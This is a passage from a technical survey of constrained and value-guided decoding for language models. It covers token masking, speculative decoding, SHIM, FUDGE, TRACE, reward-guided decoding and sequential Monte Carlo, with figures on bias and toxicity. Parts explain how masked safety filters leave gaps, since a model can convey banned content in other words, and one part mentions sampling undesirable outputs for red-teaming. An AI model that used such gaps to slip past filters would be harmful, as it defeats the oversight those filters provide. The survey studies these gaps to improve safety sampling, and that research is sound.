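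Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, found the same effect in a code model. They asked it for the function that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, an old name that no longer exists in that version, 19% to the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The mask could not block the opening "matrix", since some valid names start that way, but after "matrix_", 99.6% of the probability was on the forbidden continuation "rank". With masking, the model produced `matrix_power` 58% of the time and the correct name 20% of the time. Under the target, the correct name is about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`.

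### When masking is harmless

Masking produces exact samples from the target if M is the same for every acceptable output. Suppose every acceptable output must start with an opening brace, and the base model gives that brace a probability of 10%. The first mask removes the other 90%, but this affects all acceptable outputs equally, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change.

Masks that remove very little probability are also safe. If M is at least 0.99 for every acceptable output, no output's probability is off by more than about 1%. But small removals add up. Removing 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps leaves M at 0.37, which is harmless only if other outputs lose about as much.

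Equivalently, masking is exact when, at every step, all the allowed tokens have the same lookahead value V, which is the chance that the base model will go on to finish acceptably. Alpay and Senturk also bound the error when these values differ. Let Γ be the largest V among the allowed tokens divided by the smallest. For that step, the KL divergence from the masked distribution to the target is at most log Γ, and the total variation distance is at most √(½ log Γ). With Γ = 1.1, the bounds are 0.095 nats and 0.22. In the A/B example, Γ is 100, so the bound on KL is 4.6 nats, and the actual KL is 1.62 nats. The bound on total variation is above 1, the most that distance can be, so it is useless.

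Even simple rules can violate the condition badly. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) considers strings of 30 bits with at most 15 ones, from a base model that writes a 1 with probability 0.7. With masking, the model writes ones at the usual rate until it has used all 15, then fills the rest with zeros. Under the target distribution, ones are less likely from the start, and the first bit is a 1 with probability 0.48. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.91. A limit on how often a text may mention something could cause the same problem.

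### Speculative decoding keeps the bias

Many systems combine masking with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Without a mask, the standard acceptance rule ensures that the output follows exactly the large model's distribution. With a mask, the output generally does not follow the large model's distribution conditioned on the constraint.

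Nie and colleagues prove that speculative decoding with token masking samples from the masked distribution q instead of the target. Their result covers any method that checks the constraint only through the list of allowed tokens, applies the standard acceptance rule to masked probabilities, and correctly restores its record of the constraint after a rejection. The acceptance rule reproduces whatever distribution it is given, and these methods give it q, so they cannot sample from the target when q differs from it. The result matters mainly because the usual combination of speculative decoding with XGrammar or Outlines meets all three conditions.

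In 33 combinations of models and constraints, Nie and colleagues found that samples were within 0.007 of q in total variation, which is about the size of the sampling error. They estimate that speculative decoding makes generation 4.8 times as fast in one of their settings, without changing the bias.

They also measured the distance between q and the target for Qwen3-8B, an open model, and found that it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 across five small sets of valid outputs in JSON, a common data format. In a set of three status messages, "error" appeared 27% of the time under masking, against 8% under the target. In another set, one type of record had a probability of 44% under masking, against 1.7% under the target. A program that acts on these outputs would receive valid records in the wrong proportions.

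The largest reported distance, 0.996, is for balanced brackets. Qwen3-8B hardly ever writes a balanced string of brackets without a mask, so the target consists almost entirely of the empty string. Masking produces a distribution far from this target, but few users would want the target either. With a toy base model that writes brackets more readily, the distance was 0.42.

Masking in effect sets V to 1 for every allowed token. Weighting each token by V instead would remove the bias. When the valid outputs can be listed, a program can compute V exactly. On four of the JSON sets, with a real draft model, this reduced the average distance from 0.35 to 0.017 but slowed generation from 92 to 81 tokens per second. Most safety constraints allow far too many outputs to list. Nie and colleagues show that computing V exactly is #P-hard for general grammars even if the base model draws every token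 independently, so a simpler model would not remove the difficulty.

One approximation looks a single token ahead, using probabilities that the model has already computed. It reduced the distance by 14% on brackets but increased it on three of four JSON sets, where a single token could change which endings were possible.

### What the bias means for safety

Every finished output passes the filter, but outputs with a small M are over-represented. A small M means that the base model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens at one or more steps, so the output continues with text to which the base model gave low probability at that point.

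The claim that these outputs are more harmful or worse written than others is an inference, based on the argument that a ban acts too late. Suppose a reply opens with "Sure, here are the steps" and nearly all of its likely continuations contain a banned word. The target makes this opening rare, but masking leaves it as common as before and only changes the later wording, so the reply may convey the same content in permitted words. If the filter has gaps, masking also produces many more outputs where those gaps are likely to matter, as with the flawed classifier in the A/B example.

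Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*. They banned a list of profanities and slurs from Llama3-8B's output and used an automated service to score the toxicity of the resulting text. They compared masking with a method that approximates the target by conditioning whole texts on the same ban. The table shows how often at least one of several continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the texts are under a larger model, so lower is better.

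| Method | Toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 38.3% | 14.45 |
| Masking | 32.4% | 14.50 |
| Approximate conditioning on whole texts | 28.0% | 14.50 |

With the same word list, masking achieved a little over half the reduction that the other method did. This fits the argument, since a sentence that leads up to a slur is often hostile even if the slur is blocked. But Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether the improvement came from avoiding hostile openings. The remaining 28% also shows how little a word list covers, whichever sampler is used.

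Models can easily express a banned idea in other words. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), language models play the game Taboo, describing something without using certain words. One version masks every token that matches the stem of a banned word, which forces the model to use synonyms or longer descriptions. The game is meant to elicit these workarounds, but they would defeat a safety filter. The mask also sometimes blocks harmless words that share a stem with a banned one.

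Forcing a model onto unlikely text can also damage its reasoning. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, blocked a model's preferred token at the start of each word. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B then solved 48% of the school mathematics problems it had solved before, and the version without instruction training solved only 8%. Success at writing Python functions fell to almost zero in every model, because keywords such as "return" have no synonyms. Blocking a token at every word is much harsher than a safety mask, which leaves most words alone. The nearly constant perplexity in the toxicity experiment suggests that an occasional block does little damage to fluency.

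Local renormalisation can improve text. Many systems sample only from the k most likely tokens at each step, or from the smallest set of most likely tokens that reaches a given total probability. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compares the usual versions of these methods, which rescale at every step, with versions that rescale whole texts once. Rescaling at every step distorted the distribution but gave longer, less repetitive and generally better text. This result may not carry over to safety masks, because these methods always keep the most likely tokens and a safety mask may remove them.

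A sampler can calculate M as it generates, with almost no extra computation, and a very low value could serve as a warning. The sampler could also return each finished output with probability M and refuse otherwise. Each acceptable output would then appear with its base probability, and the refusal rate would be 1 − Z, the same as if the sampler drew one output from the base model and refused when the filter blocked it. M can also serve as an importance weight to correct masked samples, which is the basis of sequential Monte Carlo methods.

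### Correcting the bias with a parser

Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, reduces the bias using information that masking software already computes. To determine which tokens are legal, the software runs a parser, which tracks the position in the grammar, and a lexer, which tracks the partly written word or symbol. SHIM estimates V from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token.

SHIM draws 1,000 outputs from the base model without any constraint and runs each through the parser. Every token becomes a training example, labelled by whether the finished output was valid. A small model learns from these examples to predict the probability that the finished output will be valid. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction and rescales the results to sum to one. Forbidden tokens keep zero probability, so the output is still guaranteed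 to have a valid form. Fitting takes at most five minutes for each grammar and base model.

The main test used Mistral-7B-Instruct and 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits. The table shows the KL divergence from the target averaged over the grammars, and the average time per output.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |
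| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

The logistic regression beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and was also faster. Özgü and colleagues think this is because it avoids branches that force long endings. ASAp, a sampler that learns from its own dead ends, took 16.6 seconds per output and was further from the target than masking on average, although they had to stop it after 100 samples per grammar. The logistic regression also improved on masking on three of four database queries. It did worse on the query that combined two tables, where the divergence rose from 0.25 to 0.38.

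These figures may understate the bias of masking. Özgü and colleagues computed the divergence only over valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples, and rescaled each method's probabilities to sum to one over that set. The measure therefore excludes any probability a method puts on valid outputs that the base model rarely writes, and masking tends to favour those outputs.

SHIM also needs valid outputs to learn from. If the base model satisfies the constraint once in a million attempts, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no valid output. SHIM also gives the same estimate of V for any two texts that leave the parser and lexer in the same state. That works reasonably well for grammar, but a parser's state contains very little information about whether a paragraph of ordinary prose will end in dangerous instructions. Estimating V for such a constraint requires a predictor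 that takes the text itself as input.

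## Predicting whether a partial text will end safely

A sampler that knew the lookahead value V could draw exactly from the target, one token at a time. Several methods replace V with an estimate V̂ from a model that reads the text so far. At each step they multiply the base probability of each candidate token by V̂ and rescale:

q(t | s) = p₀(t | s) · V̂(st) / m̂(s), where m̂(s) = Σ p₀(t | s) V̂(st), summed over all tokens t

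Masking is the special case in which V̂ is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for forbidden ones, so m̂(s) is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Even a poor estimate of V can come much closer to the target than masking does. In the A/B example, the target gives B a probability of 1%. Masking leaves it at 50%, while an estimate of V(B) that is double the true value gives it 2%.

### Learning from finished texts

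FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the complete text will have some attribute. As with SHIM, each partial text takes the label of the complete text it came from. If the same opening occurs in both acceptable and unacceptable texts, the best prediction is the share of those texts that are acceptable, which estimates V.

This estimate is right only if the training texts come from the base model, because V is an average over the base model's completions. A classifier trained on labelled human writing learns how people finish such openings, and the base model may finish them differently. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of training leads to the same solutions as fitting the true values directly when it uses samples from the base model, known as rollouts.

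Rare endings are hard to learn. Among 1,000 rollouts in the A/B example, about 500 begin with B, and about five of those are acceptable. The standard error of V̂(B) is then 0.0044, which is small in absolute terms but 44% of the true value. Only relative errors affect the sampler, because rescaling cancels any factor shared by all the candidates. The error does little harm here because A has a much higher value. On a hostile prompt, where every opening has a low V, errors of this size can determine which opening is most likely to be sampled.

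Rohatgi and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the base model writes random bits and only one string is acceptable. V̂ is zero throughout the first half of the string and exact after that. With 40 bits, V̂ is never wrong by more than one in a million, but a sampler would have to try about a million first halves before V̂ became informative. Standard regression guarantees don't rule this out, because they limit the absolute error, and the error has to be small compared with Z.

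A small average relative error isn't enough either if the average is over the base model's texts. Guidance makes the sampler produce texts that the base model rarely produces, and V̂ was trained on few examples of those. Rohatgi and colleagues give a case in which the average error under the base model is exponentially small, yet V̂ contains no information about an output that has half of the target distribution's probability.

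### Average reward or average factor

For a reward r, the exact V(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s. Mudgal and colleagues instead fit a value model to the average reward, U(s), and multiply each token's probability by exp(U(st)/β). This multiplier equals V(st) if all completions of st have the same reward. Otherwise it is smaller, and the difference can be large. The table shows examples with β = 1.

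| Rewards of the completions | exp(average reward) | Average of exp(reward) |
|---|---|---|
| All −1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1% chance of −100, otherwise 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1% chance of −1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.00005 | 0.99 |
| 1% chance of +100, otherwise 0 | 2.7 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |

If a prefix has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, V barely lowers its probability, because 99% of its completions are fine. Making the disaster ten times worse has no further effect. Under the target, a text with this prefix still ends in disaster with probability below 10⁻⁴⁵, because the target removes the bad completions at later tokens.

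The average reward penalises the prefix immediately because the rule is based on the assumption that nothing will steer the text afterwards. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal for choosing the next token when the base model writes everything after that token and the KL penalty applies only to it. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole texts.

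Which rule is safer depends on whether later guidance works. Suppose the first token is C or D with equal probability, all completions of C are fine, and after D the second token leads to the −100 disaster 1% of the time. The exact rule chooses D 49.7% of the time, and the average-reward rule chooses it 26.9% of the time. If the value model detects the dangerous second token, both rules avoid it. If it doesn't, the disaster rate is 0.50% for the exact rule and 0.27% for the average-reward rule. The average-reward rule thus partly protects against a later failure, but it also removes almost half of the harmless texts that begin with D.

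When high rewards are rare, the exact rule is more dangerous if the reward model makes mistakes. A prefix with a 1% chance of an absurdly high score becomes almost certain to be chosen. This is the same heavy-tail problem at the level of single tokens.

The average-reward rule doesn't work with a hard filter. Mudgal and colleagues suggest the logarithm of a safety score as a reward. With that reward and β = 1, V is the arithmetic mean of the scores, while the average-reward multiplier is their geometric mean. If half of the completions score 1 and half score 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.505 and the geometric mean is 0.1. A hard filter gives some completions a score of zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The rule would therefore forbid nearly every prefix, because nearly every prefix could end badly.

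An advantage of average rewards is that they can be added. If one value model predicts helpfulness and another predicts harmlessness, their sum is the correct value for the sum of the two rewards, with no further training. Multiplying two estimates of V doesn't reliably give the share of completions that satisfy both rules, because that share depends on how much the rules overlap.

In a second version of their method, Mudgal and colleagues fit the value model without rollouts. They train the value of each prefix to match the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and the value of each complete text to match its reward. The training texts can therefore come from any source. They also use the value model to generate text in blocks. They draw K continuations of a fixed length, keep the one with the highest value, and repeat. This reached the same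 reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates, but the resulting texts are no longer samples from the target distribution.

### Reward models applied to unfinished text

It takes less compute to skip the value model and apply an existing reward model to the partial text. ARGS, a method from 2024, adds the reward model's score, times a constant, to the log-probability of each candidate token. However, the reward model was trained only on comparisons of complete texts. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such training does not constrain the scores of partial texts. A reward model could score every partial text as zero and still be perfect on complete ones, in which case guidance would have no effect until the last token.

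Real reward models probably do carry over to partial texts to some extent, since they are smooth functions of their input. To get more reliable scores, Rashid and colleagues also train the reward model on partial texts. If people preferred one text to another, the first i tokens of the preferred text count as preferred to the first i tokens of the other. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the odds that a text with the first prefix beats a text with the second. These odds are meaningful, but they differ from V because they depend on the texts in the preference data and not on how the base model would continue.

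Guidance with these scores also doesn't sample from a single target. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) with a KL penalty has a target for complete texts, and one can write down a similar target for partial texts of each length i:

πᵢ(s) = p₀(s) exp(r(s)/β) / Zᵢ

Rashid and colleagues prove that the guided probability of the next token is proportional to πᵢ(st) / πᵢ₋₁(s), a ratio of two different RLHF policies. If both policies came from the same distribution over complete texts, the probability of s would be the sum of the probabilities of its extensions st, and the ratio would be an ordinary conditional probability. The training does not ensure that the targets for different lengths agree in this way. Rashid and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off because computing the exact next-token probabilities requires a sum over all completions.

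They tested the method on summaries written by GPT-2 Large and scored by a separate reward model. When the sampler always took the highest-scoring token, the average reward was 2.06 with training on partial texts and 1.57 without it, with standard errors of about 0.2. With random sampling it was 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. On dialogue, the method scored −0.88, while best-of-N with ten samples scored 0.17. These figures measure reward, so they don't show how close the samples were to any target.

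Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared the two approaches on 100 harmful prompts, using an independent reward model as the judge. The base model, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged −6.5. Applying a full-text reward model to partial texts raised this to −3.5, and a value model trained to predict the final reward from each prefix raised it to 13.0. On ordinary instructions, the full-text reward model lowered the score from 1.8 to −9.6, while the value model raised it to 3.1. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the value model learned from a reward model with eight billion parameters, while the full-text reward model had 1.7 billion. Still, the drop on ordinary instructions suggests that a full-text reward model's scores for partial texts can be actively misleading.

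Hu and colleagues found that their value model gave nearly the same value to every token after the first few. They got better results (16.3 on the harmful prompts) by requiring only that the average of the values along a text match its reward. This loss does not determine the individual values. A value model would satisfy it perfectly if it gave zero to every partial text and gave the last token the reward multiplied by the text's length. The improvement must therefore come from what the network happens to learn, and the values need not be estimates of U or V.

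Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step takes a lot of compute, so both groups make a further approximation by scoring only the base model's most likely candidates and giving all other tokens probability zero. Rashid and colleagues score ten candidates, so if the first word of a refusal isn't among the top ten on a hostile prompt, guidance can't select it.

### Computing the future in a simpler model

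*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) computes V exactly, but for a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that imitates the base model. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. TRACE trains this model once on samples from the base model and reuses it for every safety factor.

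The safety factor also has to be simple. It gives each token in the vocabulary a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

φ(x) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(x_T)

Before generation, TRACE works backwards from the end of the text to fill a table with the average product of the remaining weights for each hidden state and number of remaining tokens. During generation, it tracks the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. To get V̂, it averages the table's entries under these probabilities and multiplies the result by the product of the weights so far. The base model still supplies p₀(t | s), so the hidden Markov model affects only the estimate of the future.

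Suppose the text has two possible hidden states, calm and hostile, and never moves between them. Tokens have weight 1 in the calm state and average weight 0.9 in the hostile state. With ten tokens left, the table has 1 for calm and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for hostile. If one candidate token makes the calm state 90% likely, its V̂ is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.35 ≈ 0.93. If another makes it 20% likely, its V̂ is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48. The second token therefore loses about half of its probability relative to the first, even if neither is offensive on its own.

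Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on 10,000 prompts that often lead to toxic text, with 25 continuations each. An automated service scored each continuation for toxicity, and a score above 0.5 counted as toxic. DPO fine-tunes the model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The stricter version of TRACE pushes the estimates of V towards 0 or 1 before using them.

| Method (GPT-2 Large) | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct two-token sequences |
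|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 37.1% | 13.0 | 0.78 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, stricter | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |

TRACE reduced toxicity about as much as fine-tuning with DPO did, but kept the variety of the base model's text. Generating text with TRACE took about 1.1 times as long as ordinary generation, and fitting the weights for a new attribute took about ten seconds. With Gemma-2B, a newer model, TRACE reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 23% to 2%, while DPO reduced it to 6%. In a separate evaluation of the Gemma texts, GPT-4o-mini also rated TRACE's as slightly less toxic than DPO's.

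The results for FUDGE are odd. Its worst continuations were less toxic on average than the base model's, but more prompts had at least one toxic continuation. Its low perplexity and low diversity suggest repetitive text. Weng and colleagues took most of the results for competing methods from earlier papers, so the FUDGE row is weak evidence about how well a prefix classifier can do.

TRACE's results are impressive given how crude its safety factor is. The factor is a product of token weights, which ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a threat from a harmless sentence with the same words. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity better, but argue that predicting possible continuations well makes up for this. That may be true for toxicity, which depends heavily on vocabulary. But dangerous instructions can consist entirely of ordinary words, and a product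 of weights would probably fail to detect them however well TRACE predicted the continuations.

The quality of the imitation also matters, although the effect was small here. Training the hidden Markov model for Gemma on one million samples instead of ten million raised the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 2% to 3%. The stricter version had the lowest toxicity because it changed V̂ to be more cautious than the safety factor requires, so low toxicity doesn't mean that TRACE samples accurately from its target.

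### How errors grow with length

A sampler uses V̂ at every token, so small errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a base model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, each with probability 1/3, and a constraint that forbids c. Under the target, a and b are equally likely. V is (2/3)ⁿ for a text with no c and n letters left to write. In their example, V̂ is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and correct otherwise.

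The sampler then writes the letter a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. With ε = 0.1, this is 52.4%, a small change for a single letter. In a long text, the surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length H, while the random variation in their count grows only with √H. The total variation distance from the target is therefore of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. For ε = 0.1, it is about 0.19 after 100 letters, 0.55 after 1,000 and 0.98 after 10,000, although every output still satisfies the constraint.

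Random errors would do less damage than this, but a learned V̂ may well be systematically biased, for example toward polite wording.

In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, V̂ gives the correct values one token late. The base model writes random bits, and the reward makes each 1 about 2.7 times as likely as a 0 under the target, so 73% of the bits should be 1. V̂(st) is the true value of s, the text before the latest bit t, and is always within a factor of two of the true V(st). But V̂(st) is the same whether t is 0 or 1, so it cancels when the sampler rescales the probabilities. Guidance therefore has no effect, and the output has the base model's distribution, with 50% ones. The KL divergence from the output to the target is 0.12 nats per bit, or 12 nats after 100 bits.

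This kind of delay is plausible in practice because it is often easier to recognise that a text has gone wrong than to predict that it is about to. Rohatgi and colleagues trained value networks on strings in which every fifth bit was a checksum of the four before it and had to be 0. The networks learned to recognise a failed checksum much sooner than they learned to predict one from the previous four bits. A sampler that can't predict the checksum fails it half the time, so it would pass eight in a row once in 256 attempts on average.

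They saw something similar with a small language model trained to write balanced brackets. On one difficult opening, the model completed the string correctly 2.8% of the time. Token-by-token guidance with a value network trained on 10,000 completions raised this to 58%. In a related test, the sampler often made its first mistake early in the string, and the estimated value dropped soon afterwards, when the sampler could no longer undo the mistake. A sampler that can delete tokens, such as their algorithm VGB, can still respond to the drop.

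Guiding fewer tokens might limit accumulated errors. Hu and colleagues found that guiding only 20% to 80% of tokens, chosen where the base model was most uncertain, often gave higher rewards than guiding all of them. That would be surprising if their value model were accurate, although they measured reward and not distance from a target.

### Consistent estimates

Errors do not accumulate if V̂ is consistent, which means that it obeys the same averaging rule as V:

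V̂(s) = Σ p₀(t | s) V̂(st), summed over all tokens t

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a consistent V̂ is the exact lookahead value for the safety factor that gives each complete text x the weight V̂(x). Token-by-token sampling then draws exactly from the target for that factor. The only error is the difference between that factor and the intended one, and it doesn't increase with length. If V̂ is always within a factor of 1 + ε of V, the total variation distance from the intended target is at most √(2 log(1 + ε)). For ε = 0.1 this is 0.44, whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000. Without consistency, their bound is multiplied by the length.

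To see why, multiply the guided probabilities along a text x. If V̂ equals φ for complete texts, most of the terms cancel, and the result is

q(x) = p₀(x) φ(x) / m̂(start) × (the product of V̂(s) / m̂(s) over the partial texts s on the way to x)

where m̂(start) is the value of m̂ before the first token. If V̂ is consistent, V̂(s) = m̂(s) at every step and the product is 1. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, the ratio is 1.048 after each a and 0.952 after each b, so texts with many a's gain a little weight at every step. The delayed V̂ isn't consistent either, and neither are the scores of Rashid and colleagues, except by luck. TRACE's estimates obey the averaging rule for the hidden Markov model's probabilities, but the sampler uses the base model's, so errors can accumulate wherever the two differ.

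A value model fitted by regression has no particular reason to be consistent. One way to guarantee it is to train a second language model, q̃, and define V̂ by the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's:

V̂(st) = V̂(s) · q̃(t | s) / p₀(t | s)

Since the probabilities of q̃ sum to one, the averaging rule holds automatically. Rohatgi and colleagues think this explains earlier experiments in which such implicit values guided single tokens better than explicit value models did. But sampling with this V̂ is the same as sampling from q̃, so this approach requires training a language model to match the target, which may be harder than training a value model.

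A consistent V̂ can also be wrong. The only consistent estimate that equals φ on every complete text is V itself, so any other consistent estimate differs from φ on some complete texts. If it gives an unacceptable text a positive value, the sampler can produce that text, so a hard constraint still needs a final check.

If V̂ isn't consistent, the ratios V̂(s)/m̂(s) measure how much each output is over- or under-represented, as M does for masking. Sequential Monte Carlo uses these ratios to reweight a population of partial texts, with V̂ as its "twist function".

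## Sequential Monte Carlo for language models

Masking and value-guided sampling generate one text at a time. Each text appears too often or too rarely by a factor that the sampler can compute during generation, but with only one text, it can do little with this factor except refuse. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) generates several texts in parallel and uses their factors to determine which to copy and which to drop.

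### The algorithm

Each partial text is a particle. SMC needs a proposal q, which is the distribution that supplies the next token, and an estimate V̂ of the lookahead value. The proposal can be the base model, the masked model or the guided model. With N particles, the steps are:

1. Start with N empty texts.
2. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the proposal.
3. Give each particle a weight.
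4. Resample. Draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Particles with high weights tend to get several copies, and particles with low weights tend to disappear.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are complete, but don't resample after the last token.
6. Output one text, drawn with probability proportional to the last weights.

The aim is that after each step the weighted particles roughly follow the distribution proportional to p₀(s)V̂(s). When token t extends text s, the weight is therefore the growth in this product divided by the proposal's probability for the token:

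w = p₀(t | s) V̂(st) / ( q(t | s) V̂(s) )

V̂ is 1 for the empty text and φ for a complete one.

With a masking proposal, V̂ is 1 for every partial text that still has an acceptable ending. Each allowed token has proposal probability p₀(t | s)/m(s), where m(s) is the total base-model probability of the allowed tokens, so the weight is m(s). If the base model itself is the proposal, p₀ and q cancel, and the weight is V̂(st)/V̂(s). A guided proposal draws each token with probability p₀(t | s)V̂(st)/m̂(s), so the weight is m̂(s)/V̂(s).

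| Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Masked model | m(s) |
| Base model | V̂(st) / V̂(s) |
| Guided model | m̂(s) / V̂(s) |

The first and third weights don't depend on which token the proposal drew. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a given V̂, the guided proposal minimises the variance of the one-step weights. The guided proposal takes more computation than the base model because it requires V̂ for every token in the vocabulary.

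### An unbiased estimate of Z

Averaging the weights of the N particles at each step and multiplying these averages together gives an estimate of Z, written Ẑ. The expected value of Ẑ is exactly Z, whatever the number of particles and however poor V̂ is, as long as the proposal can produce every text that has nonzero probability under the target.

With one particle, the values of V̂ cancel along the text, and the product of the weights is p₀(x)φ(x)/q(x). Averaging over texts from q gives

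Σ q(x) · p₀(x) φ(x) / q(x) = Σ p₀(x) φ(x) = Z

Resampling gives a particle of weight w an average of w/w̄ copies, where w̄ is the mean weight of the particles at that step. Ẑ includes the factor w̄, and multiplying w/w̄ by w̄ gives back w, so resampling doesn't change the expected value of Ẑ.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a more general identity. Let ν(x) be the probability that a run outputs x, given its final particles and weights. Then

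average of Ẑ · ν(x) = p₀(x) φ(x) = Z · π(x)

So the outputs would follow the target exactly if each run were weighted by its Ẑ. But a user who runs SMC once gets a text whether Ẑ is high or low, so the output is biased. Golowich and colleagues show that the total variation distance between the output distribution and the target is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z| divided by 2Z.

### The A/B example

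Suppose N particles use a masking proposal, and the sampler draws one particle by weight at the end, without resampling along the way. Each particle begins with A or B with equal probability. Its final weight is the product of the probability masses that survive masking at each step, which is 1 if it began with A and 0.01 if it began with B.

With two particles, both begin with A a quarter of the time, and Ẑ is then 1. Half the time one begins with A and the other with B, Ẑ is 0.505, and the sampler picks B with probability 0.01/1.01. In the remaining quarter, both begin with B, Ẑ is 0.01, and the sampler always outputs B. The average of Ẑ is 0.505, which equals Z, but B makes up 25.5% of the output, compared with 0.99% under the target. Golowich and colleagues' bound is 0.245, which equals the actual distance from the target.

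The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the flawed classifier. This classifier passes one in ten of B's unacceptable completions, so the weight after B is 0.109.

| Particles | Outputs that begin with B | Unacceptable outputs with the flawed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 27% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 11% |
| 100 | 1.01% | 9.1% |
| Target | 0.99% | 8.9% |

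Ten particles remove most of the harm that masking adds.

Resampling during generation wouldn't change these figures, because the weights differ between particles at only one step. It matters when they differ at many steps. Suppose each step's weight is 1 or 0.5 with equal probability. After 100 steps, the number of halvings has a standard deviation of 5, so a particle with five fewer halvings than average has 32 times the weight of an average one. Without resampling, one or two particles end up with nearly all the weight, and the computation spent on the rest is wasted. Resampling reduces this waste by dropping low-weight particles early.

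A common compromise is to resample only when the weights become uneven. The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is N when all N particles have equal weight and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Between resampling steps, each particle's weight is the product of its weights from the individual steps.

### Learned twists

In the SMC literature, an estimate of future prospects such as V̂ is called a twist function. Earlier language-model samplers used hand-built information about the next few tokens, but a safety factor that scores only the finished text provides no such information. Zhao and colleagues started the line of work on learning the twist function from such a factor.

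Contrastive twist learning trains V̂ to reduce the KL divergence from the target's partial texts to the distribution proportional to p₀(s)V̂(s), summed over all lengths. It raises V̂ on partial texts from the target and lowers it on partial texts that the current V̂ makes too common. Sampling from the target is the original problem, so the method approximates the target samples it needs with importance weights or SMC. If the base model almost never produces an acceptable text, there may be no acceptable samples to learn from at first.

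Zhao and colleagues design the twist network so that one pass gives V̂ for every next token, which makes the guided proposal practical to compute. The last token can take more compute, since φ may require a separate call to a reward model for each candidate. They therefore draw the last token using an approximation of φ and use the true φ in its weight. They apply the method to generating positive and negative reviews, filling gaps in text, and deliberately drawing undesirable outputs from a model to help testers find failures. Their estimates of Z also give upper and lower bounds on log Z, which they use to measure a sampler's accuracy.

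SMC converges to the same distribution as N grows even if the twist is wrong, because the final weight uses φ itself. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues where V̂ is one token late, token-by-token guidance produces 50% ones, while the target has 73%. In SMC, a particle that has just added a 1 gets its higher weight one step later, and the next resampling copies it. With ten particles, SMC produces roughly 70% ones.

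### Correcting masks in practice

In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) split the constraint into a fast part, such as a grammar, and a slow part, such as running a partial program. The fast part supplies a mask, which they use as the proposal, while the slow part affects only the weights. This works if the constraint divides cleanly into these two parts, and the fast part still has to run on large sets of tokens.

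*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sample from the masked distribution without checking the whole vocabulary. The sampler draws a token from the base model and checks it. If the token is forbidden, the sampler removes it and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the masked distribution, and finding it usually takes two or three checks. On one task this was about 50 times as fast as full masking.

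The weight is now a problem, because m(s) is a sum over all allowed tokens and the sampler has checked only a few. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by continuing the draw until they find a second allowed token, which may be the same as the first:

estimate of m(s) = (1 − r) / (n + 1)

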